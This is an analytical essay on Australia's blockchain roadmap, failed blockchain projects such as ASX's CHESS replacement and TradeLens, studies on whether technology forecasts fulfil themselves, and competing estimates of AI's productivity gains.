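In February 2020 Australia's Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources published *The National Blockchain Roadmap*, a five-year plan. Its executive summary opens with Gartner's forecast, rounded to "over US$175 billion" by 2025 and more than US$3 trillion by 2030. TokenPost's *Australia releases National Blockchain Roadmap* and crypto.news' *Australia Releases Updated National Blockchain Roadmap* quoted a further sentence, in which the government said it was acting "to make this a reality". A PDF of the Roadmap contains the forecast but not that sentence, so the two trade outlets may have been quoting another version or a web page. iTnews' *Feds reveal national blockchain roadmap* reported that the government was confident Australia could secure its share of the US$175 billion by following the plan's 12 steps.

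The Roadmap uses its sources selectively. It cites the Gartner release with the 90 per cent warning, but says only that "many" platforms will need replacing soon and treats this as a reason to develop common standards. It does not mention that Gartner thought most projects were stuck.

The Roadmap also softened the findings of the government's own Digital Transformation Agency. The agency had received A$700,000 to study blockchain for public services, after a personal request from Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister. Riley, in *DTA dumps on blockchain, again*, reported that the agency spent only A$200,000. The agency told senators that for every use of blockchain they might consider, a better technology already existed. It refused to write a roadmap because it thought plans should start from people's problems. The Roadmap includes the advice to start from the problem but omits the finding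 that other technologies were better.

The Roadmap's eight-member advisory committee was closer to the industry. The deputy chair ran the trade body Blockchain Australia, and another member, Leanne Kemp, had founded Everledger, which used blockchain to trace diamonds.

The Australian government supported blockchain before it published the Roadmap. *Advancing Australia's blockchain industry*, the Department of Industry's March 2019 announcement that the Roadmap was coming, listed A$350,000 for work on international standards and A$100,000 to send companies to a conference in New York. The department had backed the standards work since late 2016, before Gartner published its forecast. So the forecast did not start the government's interest, though it gave ministers a large number to use in explaining it.

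### The money and the pilots

None of the Roadmap's 12 steps came with a budget. A steering committee replaced the advisory committee and set up working groups on supply chains and on credentials such as degrees (Bushell-Embling, 2020, *National Blockchain Roadmap working groups formed*). Members came from universities and companies including IBM, Microsoft and Deloitte, and the groups were to report in early 2021. Technology Decisions' *Two working groups established for Aussie blockchain roadmap* (2020) describes two more groups, on cybersecurity and the cost of complying with regulations.

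The October 2020 budget included A$6.9 million in new money for two blockchain pilots, compared with A$29.2 million for 5G mobile networks, according to a government announcement in PM Transcripts, the official archive of prime ministers' statements. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the official in charge of the Roadmap called the blockchain funding "a huge win" and the government's biggest investment in the sector.

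According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Blockchain Pilot Grants to support industry transformation* (2021), Everledger won A$3 million to develop digital certificates for minerals such as lithium and cobalt. Convergence.Tech, a blockchain company, won A$2.66 million to automate the reporting of excise tax on alcohol.

Convergence.Tech's system recorded spirits on a private blockchain as they moved from the still to the barrel, the bottle and the wholesaler, so that the tax office could track them. The company's *To Excise and Beyond* (2022) estimated, from modelling with the consultancy KPMG, that a national version would bring in an extra A$45 million a year. That is about 8 per cent of the alcohol tax that the government fails to collect. The company asked for a full roll-out, but none appears to have followed. It made a good case for the system but a weaker one for using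 a blockchain, because distillers already had to report to the tax office and trust it, so the office could have run an ordinary database.

CSIRO, the national science agency and a partner in the Everledger project, wrote in *Certifying future minerals trade* that the project was to produce a prototype. In April 2023 Everledger went into administration after a new investor's money failed to arrive. Jones put its earlier outside investment at more than A$51.7 million, about 17 times the grant, in *Everledger, the blockchain startup from Queensland's former chief entrepreneur, enters administration*. The company had therefore depended far more on investors' confidence than on the government's.

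The pilots did help the forecast to spread. Convergence.Tech's report and a CSIRO article on the skills that blockchain employers want both repeat Gartner's figures and cite the Roadmap as the source. A reader of the CSIRO article would think the forecast was the Australian government's own and would have no reason to look up what Gartner had said about failed projects. UUNET's claim about Internet traffic gained authority in the same way once the US Commerce Department printed it.

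In a blockchain policy last updated in 2023, the government told its agencies to consider whether the technology was the best way to get the result they wanted. The Digital Transformation Agency had said something similar at the start. Australian Government Architecture's *Blockchain policy* now marks the policy as outdated, pending a revision in 2026.

The Roadmap led to the pilot grants, which were set up to carry it out. But A$6.9 million was too little to affect whether Gartner's forecast of US$175 billion came true, and the government would probably have written a plan without that forecast. China, Singapore and the Netherlands were already encouraging companies to try blockchain, and the Roadmap suggested that Australia could do the same.

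### The stock exchange and the shipping platform

The Australian stock exchange, ASX, spent much more. Its system for settling trades, known as CHESS, records who owns which shares and exchanges them for money. ASX began looking for a replacement in 2015 and announced in December 2017 that it would use distributed ledger technology, the broader category that includes blockchains. Its chief executive said this would cut customers' costs and put Australia "at the forefront of innovation in financial markets". The Roadmap presented the project as a showcase and gave early 2021 as the expected launch date.

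By August 2022 the date had slipped to late 2024, according to iTnews' *ASX halts its blockchain-based core replacement*, and ASX hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software. On 17 November ASX (2022) announced that it would reassess the whole project and write off A$245 million to A$255 million. Trading firms had spent an estimated A$100 million preparing their own systems, according to Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project*. The write-off and the firms' spending together came to about 50 times the budget for the government's two pilots. The head of the financial regulator called it "altogether unsatisfactory" that such problems had emerged so late.

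Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) traced the difficulties to four causes, which the trade publication PostTrade 360° lists as latency, concurrency, batch processing and technical constraints. Latency is the delay in each step, and concurrency is the problem of many transactions needing the same record at once. If each update took a twentieth of a second and updates to one record had to queue, a million updates would take almost 14 hours. Batch processing, in which the exchange settles a large bundle of trades together, makes such queues more likely. Central databases have queues too, but these usually move faster because fewer messages pass between separate parts of the system.

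In a later review for the regulator, EY counted 45 recommendations in Accenture's report. In November 2023, ASX chose a replacement from Tata Consultancy Services that did not depend on the abandoned design.

IBM and the shipping line Maersk launched TradeLens, a platform for shipping documents, in 2018. A container crossing an ocean may need paperwork from an exporter, a trucking company, two ports, two customs services and a bank, and TradeLens was meant to give all of them the same up-to-date records. In 2019 two of Maersk's largest competitors, MSC and CMA CGM, agreed to join, and the partners said the platform would cover nearly half of the world's container cargo.

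In November 2022, less than two weeks after ASX's announcement, Maersk and IBM said they would close TradeLens. Maersk said the platform worked but could not become a viable business because the industry as a whole had not joined. The partners did not disclose its cost. Competitors had been wary of a platform owned by Maersk from the beginning, and several shipping lines and port operators, including China's COSCO, had backed a different network.

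Gartner's forecast may have encouraged these companies, but they had other reasons to begin. IBM sold blockchain services, Maersk wanted to get rid of paper, and ASX needed to replace its old settlement system. Enthusiasm in the industry probably affected the choice of technology more than the decision to spend. ASX, for example, could have built its new system without a blockchain.

### What grew instead

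Blockchain use did grow, but mostly in finance. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a constant price, usually one US dollar. Its issuer holds dollars or government debt to back it. The total value of stablecoins passed $300 billion in October 2025. Tokenised assets, which are claims recorded on a blockchain to things such as government bonds or gold, were worth tens of billions more.

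The $300 billion total is larger than Gartner's $176 billion for 2025, but the two measure different things. Buying a stablecoin swaps a dollar for another form of it. Businesses benefit from cheaper payments or easier access to dollars, and from the interest that issuers earn. At 4 per cent, $300 billion earns $12 billion a year, about 7 per cent of Gartner's figure, and part of that $12 billion is interest that holders have given up.

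The World Economic Forum's survey item is easier to check because it concerned assets. World GDP was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so the 10 per cent threshold was about $11.7 trillion. Stablecoins and tokenised assets totalled about 0.3 per cent of GDP. Adding every cryptocurrency, including Bitcoin, brings the total to about $3 trillion at the end of 2025, or less than 3 per cent. To reach the threshold by 2027, the respondents' average date, that total would have to roughly quadruple in two years.

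This growth also did not come from the uses the plans had promoted. PwC expected the largest gains from tracking products, and the Roadmap analysed wine exports, credentials and banks' identity checks. The Roadmap also mentioned a gold token issued with the state-owned Perth Mint, and the excise pilot tested payments in a stablecoin from the bank ANZ, but these were sidelines. In 2023 the legal publisher Chambers already described rising Australian interest in stablecoins for payments and in tokenised assets.

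Australian policy has moved the same way, from promoting blockchain across the economy to regulating digital assets. In June 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) responded to a parliamentary report by pointing to its digital asset reforms. It said its future work would not include a review of decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups governed by rules written into blockchain software.

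### Why shared belief was not enough

Blockchain seemed like a technology whose adoption a forecast could increase. Suppose a shared record of shipments costs each firm $100,000 a year and saves it $2,000 for every trading partner that also uses it. A firm gains by joining only if more than 50 of its partners join. If each firm expects 20 partners to join, none will, but if each expects 100, they will all join and each will gain $100,000 a year. A trusted forecast of wide adoption could raise firms' expectations enough for them all to join.

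The Roadmap describes the Australian Red Cross's trial of blockchain certificates for volunteers' background checks. It says the certificates' usefulness depended on other organisations agreeing to issue and recognise them, which it calls "a digital coordination problem". CSIRO's researchers argued that organisations are more likely to join when they expect others to. They warned that blockchain might never become widely productive if people saw no reason to leave their existing systems.

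In the example, an ordinary shared database might offer the same savings for $40,000 a year. It would pay for itself with just over 20 partners, so a firm that expected everyone to join some shared system would still have no reason to prefer the blockchain. Australia's universities already had such an alternative in My eQuals, which opened in 2017 and lets graduates of 47 universities in Australia and New Zealand share official transcripts online from a central repository. When RMIT University offered students the option of putting certificates on a blockchain, 55 people did so, and the university found that many participants did not fully understand why they would want to.

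The savings also have to reach the firms that pay. The Roadmap lists this among the obstacles in the wine industry, where many companies along the supply chain would benefit but one or two might bear the cost. If a winery pays $100,000 and importers, retailers and customs officers get most of the savings, it should refuse even if it is sure that everyone else will join. A forecast cannot correct this, though a contract that shares the costs might.

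Firms also can't tell from a forecast of a large total which network to join. A shipping line that believed in $3.1 trillion of business value could decide to build its own platform instead of handing data to one owned by Maersk. The more valuable it expected the network to be, the more reason it had to keep a competitor from controlling it. Forecasts of online trade had similar results in 2000, when they drew too many founders into the same industries.

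ASX ran the only settlement system for the Australian share market, so brokers had to follow its plans and spent millions preparing. Belief and compulsion brought every participant to the new system, but the software still could not do the job.

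## Studies that isolate the effect of a forecast

Historical cases cannot show how much difference a forecast made, because we cannot observe what would have happened without it. The claim in the late 1990s that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days is one example.

Comparing people who heard optimistic forecasts with people who heard gloomy ones does not isolate the effect of the forecasts. Suppose consultants forecast a robot boom in Poland and a slump in Spain, and Polish companies then buy more robots. The forecasts may have caused the difference, or the consultants may have predicted it because they noticed that Polish wages were rising and that companies there were already asking for quotes on robots.

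Researchers therefore look for something that changes the forecast but is unrelated to the prospects of whatever is being forecast. Random assignment does this best, as in the experiments on teachers' expectations. Where that is impossible, they may be able to use a chance event in a forecaster's career or business.

### Optimistic and cautious forecasters at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts for its 189 member countries twice a year. A "mission chief" leads the team that makes each country's forecast, and the IMF regularly moves chiefs between countries. Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, used these moves to study what happens to a country whose forecasts are too optimistic. Beaudry and Willems (2018), a working paper with the same title, gives more detail on the method and estimates.

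In a survey cited in the working paper, 75 per cent of national authorities agreed that the IMF's forecasts were valuable to their economic policy. Between 1990 and 2016 the forecasts for the following year were on average 0.58 percentage points too high. The IMF predicted only 258 of the 1,094 recessions a year in advance, counting any year in which output per person fell as a recession.

A simple comparison of forecast errors with recessions would mislead, because a recession itself pulls average growth below the forecast. Suppose the IMF forecasts growth of 4 per cent a year for three years, and the economy grows by 4 per cent in each of the first two years and then shrinks by 2 per cent. Average growth is 2 per cent, so the forecast was 2 points too high, but only because of the recession. Over-optimistic forecasts and recessions would therefore go together even if nobody had ever read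 a forecast.

Beaudry and Willems got round this with an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only by doing so. Their instrument was the mission chief's record in other countries. They worked in four steps:

1. They estimated how optimistic each chief tended to be by comparing forecasts with actual growth, allowing for differences between countries and years. They identified 705 chiefs, of whom 475 had led teams for more than one country.
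2. For each country, they used only the chief's record elsewhere. If a chief had covered Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, the score for Rwanda came from Albania and Thailand alone, so Rwanda's own bad luck could not affect it.
3. They measured how well this score predicted errors in the country's three-year forecasts. A chief whose forecasts elsewhere had been 1 point too high made forecasts about 0.1 points too high.
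4. They estimated how much the part of the error that came from the chief raised the risk of recession in the third year. Their figures imply that a chief with a score 1 point higher raised it by about 1.7 percentage points. Dividing 1.7 by 0.1 gives the effect of a full point of over-optimism, about 17 percentage points.

They then added a second instrument, the error in the team's forecast for the first year alone, as a sign of the team's general mood. With both instruments, each point of over-optimism raised the risk of recession by about 8 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 25 per cent. This estimate is more precise, but the second instrument is easier to doubt, since the first-year error may have come from a drought or a bank failure that was still hurting the economy in the third year. A statistical check suggested that at least one instrument was unsound in the simplest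 version of the calculation, but not when they allowed for debt, inflation and trade.

The published paper also estimates that overestimating average annual growth by 1 point reduced growth three years later by about 1 point, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *The downside of great expectations* (2022).

Beaudry and Willems followed economies in the years after the IMF raised a forecast. Growth was faster for about two years, then slower from the fourth year. Borrowing seems to be the main reason for the slowdown. Relative to output, private borrowing rose quickly, government debt rose from the second year, and investment fell. People and governments apparently spent the expected income on consumption before it arrived. This part of the study doesn't separate unwarranted optimism from the justified kind, such as a forecast that anticipates a new oil field. Beaudry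 and Willems found the slowdown even though including justified optimism should make it harder to detect.

The early boom is consistent with research on errors in US output statistics. When statisticians overstated output and later revised it down, economic activity tended to be higher after the initial announcement. So an over-optimistic growth forecast can be self-fulfilling for a year or two and self-defeating after that.

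The method assumes that the IMF does not send its optimists to countries heading for trouble, and that a chief affects the economy only through the forecast. The first assumption seems reasonable, because the IMF would have to know both who its optimists were and where recessions were coming, and it is bad at predicting recessions. Assignments are not fully random, though, since experienced chiefs tend to get the prominent countries with IMF loans. The second assumption is weaker, because chiefs and their teams also advise governments. An optimistic chief might recommend a looser budget, and some of the damage would then come from that advice. It would be just as hard to separate the effects of forecasts and advice for a consultancy that sells both.

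Beaudry and Willems found no effect when they looked only at advanced economies. They consider this reassuring because banks, rating agencies and others also publish forecasts there, so one IMF official should matter less. If optimistic chiefs did harm in some other way, it would probably have shown up there too. In poorer countries, however, a chief's record elsewhere predicted forecast errors less well, so the estimates for the countries that matter most are less reliable than those for the whole sample. The American Economic Association illustrates the study's main finding with Portugal, which borrowed heavily in the 2000s in the belief that European integration would bring growth. But Portugal is an advanced economy, so it is an example of borrowing on optimism, not of the IMF's influence.

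A consultancy's forecast of a technology market probably has a smaller effect than an IMF growth forecast. A finance ministry needs a growth figure to decide how much it can borrow, whereas a board considering robots mainly needs to know how much they would save. Consultancies also have many competitors, as the IMF does in rich countries. However, the study compares IMF mission chiefs with one another, so it provides little evidence of what happens when every forecaster is too optimistic at once, as most were about online trade in 2000.

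### Companies that lost an analyst

Banks' sell-side analysts are closer to consultancies, because they write about individual companies and their markets. But companies that lose an analyst can't simply be compared with companies that keep theirs. As François Derrien of the business school HEC Paris explained in its magazine, research@hec, a company may lose its analyst because it has already cut its investment.

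Derrien and Kecskés (2013), in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, looked instead at brokers that closed or merged. If two brokers merge and both employ an analyst who covers the same toy maker, the new firm needs only one of them, so the toy maker loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own business. Derrien and Kecskés compared the change in such companies' investment with the change at similar companies that had lost no analyst. The companies that lost an analyst cut their investment by 1.9 per cent of total assets and their financing by 2.0 per cent. For a company with $500 million of assets, that is about $10 million less investment.

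Their explanation is that investors know less about a company that fewer analysts follow, so they demand a higher return to lend to it or buy its shares. Some projects are then no longer worth the cost. Virginia Tech's *Investing* (2013), a university news story about the study, reports that the effect was larger for companies that were smaller, short of finance or followed by few analysts to begin with. This supports the explanation, since one analyst makes little difference to a company that many others cover.

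Analysts may also influence how companies use their money. Degeorge, Derrien and colleagues (2013) found that companies that lost an analyst moved away from the investment, debt and other policies the analyst had favoured. The effect was stronger for young companies and those with high market valuations, two traits of the typical technology start-up.

More analyst coverage does not necessarily lead to more new technology. *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage*, which also relied on outside shocks to the number of analysts, found that companies followed by more analysts produced fewer patents, and that those patents had less impact. The paper attributes this to analysts pressing managers to meet short-term targets. Analyst coverage could well lead a company to invest more in total but less in research that takes ten years to pay off.

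None of these studies isolates the effect of a forecast. When an analyst leaves, a company loses the analyst's reports, recommendations and difficult questions to managers as well as the profit forecasts. The studies still make it more believable that a place on a Gartner chart affects a small vendor's ability to raise money. When two industry analyst firms merge, researchers could compare vendors that both firms had covered with vendors that only one had covered.

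### Company names and share prices

During the Internet boom, some companies added ".com" to their names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that announced such a change in 1998 or 1999. Over the 10 days around the announcement, their shares rose on average about 74 per cent more than would normally have been expected, and they did not fall back afterwards. The extra gain was similar for companies with a great deal of Internet business and companies with almost none.

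Blockchain names had a similar effect, though the gains were less lasting. Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, studied companies that put "blockchain" or "bitcoin" in their names and found unusual gains for two months, followed by unusual losses five months after the change. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, in *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, compared such companies with others that had taken ordinary new names, 82 in all. They found that the premium lasted for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with Jain and Jain's result. They also found that short-term profitability fell, and that in most cases only the company's name had changed, not its business.

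Stephanie Cheng and three co-authors summarise their study in *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). It covers the first time each of 82 American companies mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency in a Form 8-K, a regulatory filing that reports important events to investors. They classed a company as "speculative" if it had no real commitment to the technology or track record in it. Shares in speculative companies jumped, but most of the gain disappeared within 30 days. Shares in companies with real blockchain businesses barely moved, probably because investors already knew about those businesses.

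*I am a blockchain too*, a larger study of 713 announcements worldwide, found a smaller average gain of about 5 per cent on the day. The gain was larger for small companies, for American ones and for announcements in late 2017 and early 2018, when bitcoin was near its peak. Companies choose when to change their names, and they have good reason to do it when investors are excited. The 74 per cent gain from 1998 and 1999 therefore measures what a name was worth during a boom, and would be a poor guide to other years.

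The pattern has continued with AI. *A rose ai by any other name* (Brown, 2026) describes the shoe company Allbirds, which announced in April 2026 that it would sell its shoe business, rent out computing power for AI and call itself NewBird AI. Its shares rose from just over $2 to more than $24, then fell below $10. Brown also describes Algorhythm, a former karaoke company whose plan to cut empty truck journeys by 70 per cent tripled its share price. Shares in three established logistics companies fell by 15 to 25 per cent on the same news. Algorhythm has not shipped a product, and its shares have since lost the whole gain.

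Consultancy forecasts presumably contributed to the excitement that made ".com" and "blockchain" valuable words, but none of these studies tests that, because they begin when investors are already excited. They also mostly measure share prices, whereas a forecast of adoption fulfils itself only if people then build or buy the technology. A high share price can help, because the company can raise money by selling fewer shares, but Cheng and her co-authors noted that few of the companies writing about blockchain had developed a successful project.

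### Experiments on what managers believe

Economists have recently begun to change managers' beliefs about technology at random, which is nearer to testing a forecast.

Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025) reports a trial that used a large survey of German firms. According to the trial's registration, Menkhoff's *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), one group learned in June 2024 of studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and another learned how many firms in its industry were using AI. Firms in these groups became more optimistic about AI's potential. A year later, they were more likely to have adopted it if the person who had answered the survey had a lot of authority over such decisions. This is the best evidence that a published number about a technology can lead companies to adopt it, but the number has much less effect when it reaches someone who can't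 act on it.

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used the Bank of Italy's annual survey to ask managers at about 3,000 firms what share of similar companies already used AI or robots. They then told half of the managers the real figure. Managers had guessed about 25 percentage points too low on average. Among firms that were not told the figure, 38 per cent planned to use robots by 2027, and the share was 6.7 percentage points higher among those that were. Plans to use AI did not change significantly, perhaps because about half of the firms already planned to use it.

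The robot result fits the coordination examples for blockchain. Cullen and colleagues estimated that expecting one more percentage point of competitors to adopt advanced technologies raised a firm's chance of planning to use robots by 0.7 percentage points. They measured plans rather than purchases, but they hope to check the plans later against tax and customs records.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested the effect of expert estimates, which are closer to what consultancies publish. They invited all of Germany's registered tax advisers to a survey and showed a random selection estimates from a research institute of the Federal Employment Agency that software could already do 100 per cent of tax clerks' work and 62 per cent of tax advisers'. Those who saw the estimates raised their own, expected higher revenue and profits, and were more likely to plan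 to adopt AI and train their staff. Their hiring plans and actual job advertisements did not change.

So the estimates made the advisers more interested in the technology but did not lead them to act on its most obvious consequence. A forecast that AI will replace tax clerks could help sell software to tax firms without changing the number of clerks, at least at first.

All three experiments gave managers accurate or carefully researched facts about the present. A market forecast for 2030 is less certain, and managers know that its publisher may profit from excitement about the technology. They may discount it heavily, or trust a familiar consultancy more than an economist's survey.

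### How to test a consultancy's forecast

No published study appears to have randomly assigned firms to see a consultancy's own forecast. Such a study would not be hard to design, because consultancies publish very different forecasts of the same thing, as they did for online trade between businesses. Researchers could find a high and a low current forecast for warehouse robots and show some firms the high one, some the low one and some neither, without inventing a number or deceiving anyone. If they included the consultancy's name for half of the firms shown each forecast, they could also tell whether firms respond to the number or to who published it.

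The researchers would then ask each firm how many of its competitors it expected to buy robots, and check invoices or customs records for the next three years. They could then calculate the forecast's reaction strength, which is how much the outcome changes when the published forecast changes by one unit. For example, suppose that raising a forecast of robot adoption by 10 points raises the adoption the average firm expects among its competitors by 2 points. If the Italian estimate of 0.7 holds, firms' own planned adoption rises by 1.4 points, and the reaction strength is 0.14. Economists have an estimate of how firms' plans respond to what they expect of competitors, but none of how those expectations respond to a forecast.

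Sample size would be a problem. If 30 per cent of firms would buy robots even without the forecast, a study with 1,500 firms in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 33,000 firms in each group. One point is a plausible effect for a single forecast, and across a whole economy it could be worth billions.

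An experiment on scattered firms would also miss some of the effect. Robot makers would not build a factory because a few hundred survey respondents had seen a higher forecast, and customers who had seen it would not know that others had seen it too. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing whole industries or regions at random and sending the same forecast to every firm, supplier and trade newspaper in each. They would need many industries or regions, since each would count as little more than one observation.

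A cheaper study could copy the method of Beaudry and Willems. Industry analysts also differ in optimism, and some move from one technology to another. A researcher could measure each analyst's optimism from past forecasts for other markets, then check whether spending on a technology rose when a more optimistic analyst took over its coverage. The spending figures would have to come from a census or tax records, not from the analysts' own firms. The main weakness would be that analysts who like exciting technologies may ask to cover the ones that are about to grow, so the researcher would have to concentrate on changes that followed a retirement or resignation.

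## AI forecasts and the investment boom, 2017 to 2026

Nobody has yet run such an experiment with a consultancy's forecast of AI, the technology on which companies are spending most. Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI investment at $1.1 trillion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than five times what Odlyzko thought companies wasted on networks in the whole telecoms boom.

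Forecasts of AI's value began before the boom. In 2017, PwC estimated that AI would add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030, and the table compares this with the main later forecasts. Marketing AI Institute, a training company, summarises McKinsey's 2023 estimate, and EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports McKinsey's latest estimate.

| Forecaster and date | What the figure measures | Forecast |
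|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | Addition to world GDP by 2030 | $15.7 trillion |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Yearly value of generative AI to businesses | $2.6–4.4 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Increase in world GDP over ten years | 7 per cent, or about $7 trillion |
| McKinsey, October 2026 | Yearly value of AI in selected tasks where it pays | $2.52 trillion, or $1.67 trillion if AI costs 30 per cent more |
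| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | Worldwide investment in AI | $1.1 trillion in 2026, $1.8 trillion in 2027 |

Only the last row is a forecast of spending. The others are forecasts of value, and they do not all measure the same thing. McKinsey's 2023 range is an estimate of what businesses could gain from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, with no date for those gains. The headline of an Editorji news item, *AI to contribute $4.4 trillion annually to global economy*, turned the top of that range into an unqualified prediction.

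McKinsey's 2026 figure is also not a forecast of economic growth. Its analysts compared the cost of labour in 831 occupations with the cost of using AI and having people check and correct the results. They added up the savings wherever AI was cheaper, but left out what companies would spend on training and reorganisation.

McKinsey's total is very sensitive to the price of AI. Suppose a law firm pays $100 to have a contract reviewed by hand. If AI does it for $50 and a lawyer checks the result for $20, the firm saves $30. When the AI costs 30 per cent more, the saving falls to $15. For a harder contract that also costs $100 by hand, where the AI costs $70 and the check $20, the same rise turns a saving of $10 into a loss of $11, and the firm goes back to doing the work by hand. Because savings shrink on some tasks and disappear on others, a 30 per cent rise in costs cut McKinsey's total by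 34 per cent.

### From a list of tasks to a share of GDP

Goldman's 2023 forecast included a rise of 1.5 percentage points a year in US productivity growth. The MIT economist Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, asked whether gains on that scale were plausible. His method starts from the tasks that make up people's jobs and has four steps:

1. Find the tasks that AI could do. He used a study in which the AI model GPT-4 rated 19,265 tasks from a US government database. He counted a task only if AI could take on more than half of the work in it. Weighted by wages, such tasks made up 20 per cent of the economy.
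2. Estimate how many of them companies will hand to AI. A study of computer vision, which interprets images, found that automation would pay within ten years in 23 per cent of the tasks that AI could do. Taking 23 per cent of 20 per cent gives 4.6 per cent.
3. Estimate the saving on each task. ChatGPT sped up writing by 40 per cent in one experiment, and an AI assistant sped up customer service by 14 per cent in another. The average is 27 per cent. Labour is only 53.5 per cent of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 14.4 per cent.
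4. Multiply the results of the second and third steps. The answer is about 0.66 per cent.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by less than 0.07 per cent a year over ten years. He thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he lowered the limit to 0.53 per cent over the ten years. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity because of extra investment, by 0.93 to 1.16 per cent over the same period in his main calculation.

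Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the formula Acemoglu used and got 6.8 per cent in 2024. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, has a table that starts with Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them one at a time with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Change | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66 per cent |
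| AI could do 60 per cent of tasks instead of 20 | 2.0 per cent |
| Companies use it for 50 per cent of those instead of 23 | 4.3 per cent |
| It saves 40 per cent of labour costs instead of 27 | 6.4 per cent |
| Labour is 57 per cent of costs instead of 53.5 | 6.8 per cent |

None of the changes is implausible, but together they make the estimate ten times as large. If companies used AI for every task it could do, Aghion and Bunel's other inputs would give 13.7 per cent, not far from Goldman's 1.5 points a year. Goldman's figure may be for a different measure of productivity, however.

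Some of the largest published figures leave out the later steps. The $4.5 trillion in *WEF Says AI Can Unlock $4.5 Trillion if CEOs Fix Execution*, a PYMNTS trade news report, is the total wages paid in the United States for work that AI could "automate or assist", including the wages of people who would still do most of that work. Applying Acemoglu's figures of 23 per cent for adoption and 27 per cent for labour savings gives a saving of about $280 billion.

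### Where belief enters

The share of tasks that AI could do makes the biggest difference in the table, but a forecast can hardly change it directly. Whether an AI system can draft a contract doesn't depend on what PwC has published. Experiments can measure the saving on each task. A forecast could more easily change the adoption rate, which depends on what managers decide. Managers in the Italian experiment planned to buy more robots once they learned how many of their competitors had them.

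Adoption is also the input with the least evidence. Acemoglu took his 23 per cent from computer vision, had no estimate for other kinds of AI, and wrote that applying the figure to them was "not an innocuous step". In a 2026 model published by the AI company Anthropic, Anton Korinek and colleagues assumed that companies would use AI for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of suitable work by 2030. Their three scenarios, which also differ in other ways, give productivity gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent over six years. With everything else held at the middle scenario's values, increasing adoption from 20 to 60 per cent raises the gain from about 1.6 to 4.9 per cent.

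Forecasters sometimes say that their estimates depend on adoption. IDC (2026) estimated that AI would add $22.5 trillion of economic value, but wrote that this was "not a guarantee" and required companies to move from pilot projects to wide use. A manager who reads the forecast and approves a wider roll-out helps to meet that condition.

If such forecasts together persuaded companies to use AI for ten more of every hundred tasks it could do, the ten-year productivity gain would rise from 0.66 to 0.95 per cent on Acemoglu's inputs, and from 6.8 to 8.2 per cent on Aghion and Bunel's. Belief in the forecasts could therefore add noticeably to the gain, but not enough to raise Acemoglu's estimate to Goldman's.

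Even this overstates the effect. Acemoglu's 23 per cent is the share of tasks for which AI is worth its cost. If a forecast leads companies to use AI for the other 77 per cent, spending and adoption rise but productivity falls. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost*, add that the same tool yields less when many layers of management separate a company's AI specialists from the people doing the work. They cite an experiment in which consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

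Belief in the forecasts could do more good by making AI cheaper. In the computer vision study, if costs fell by 10 per cent a year, the share of tasks worth automating would rise from 23 to as much as 30 per cent. That would raise Acemoglu's estimated gain to about 0.9 per cent. An investment boom can lower costs, but it can also raise them. McKinsey listed shortages of specialised chips and of power for data centres among the pressures that could make AI more expensive, and a building boom worsens both shortages.

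### Is Acemoglu's estimate out of date?

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu left out the most important ways AI could raise growth, chiefly faster research. It argues that productivity growth might double if scientists in more fields could make discoveries by using large amounts of computing power. Acemoglu had set such advances aside because he thought them unlikely within ten years.

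That judgement looks much weaker now. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) write that the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. They still expect growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, not the 10 per cent or more that many people at AI companies predict, because new capabilities take time to change the economy. Even that rate would be extraordinary for a rich country, and it is far above any estimate in Acemoglu's paper.

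The experiments behind his savings figure are also old. Participants in the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022. In Newsroom America's *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026), Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Salesforce and Meta, says that one to three people working with AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) can now build software that once needed dozens. If three people do what 24 did, the labour saving is 88 per cent, compared with his 27 per cent.

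Acemoglu accepts that AI has advanced quickly. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, his slides for a World Bank talk in May 2026, Acemoglu (2026) described a "breakneck pace of developments" but called the results mixed. In October he wrote that current models undoubtedly had "impressive capabilities", in an exchange that the economist Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

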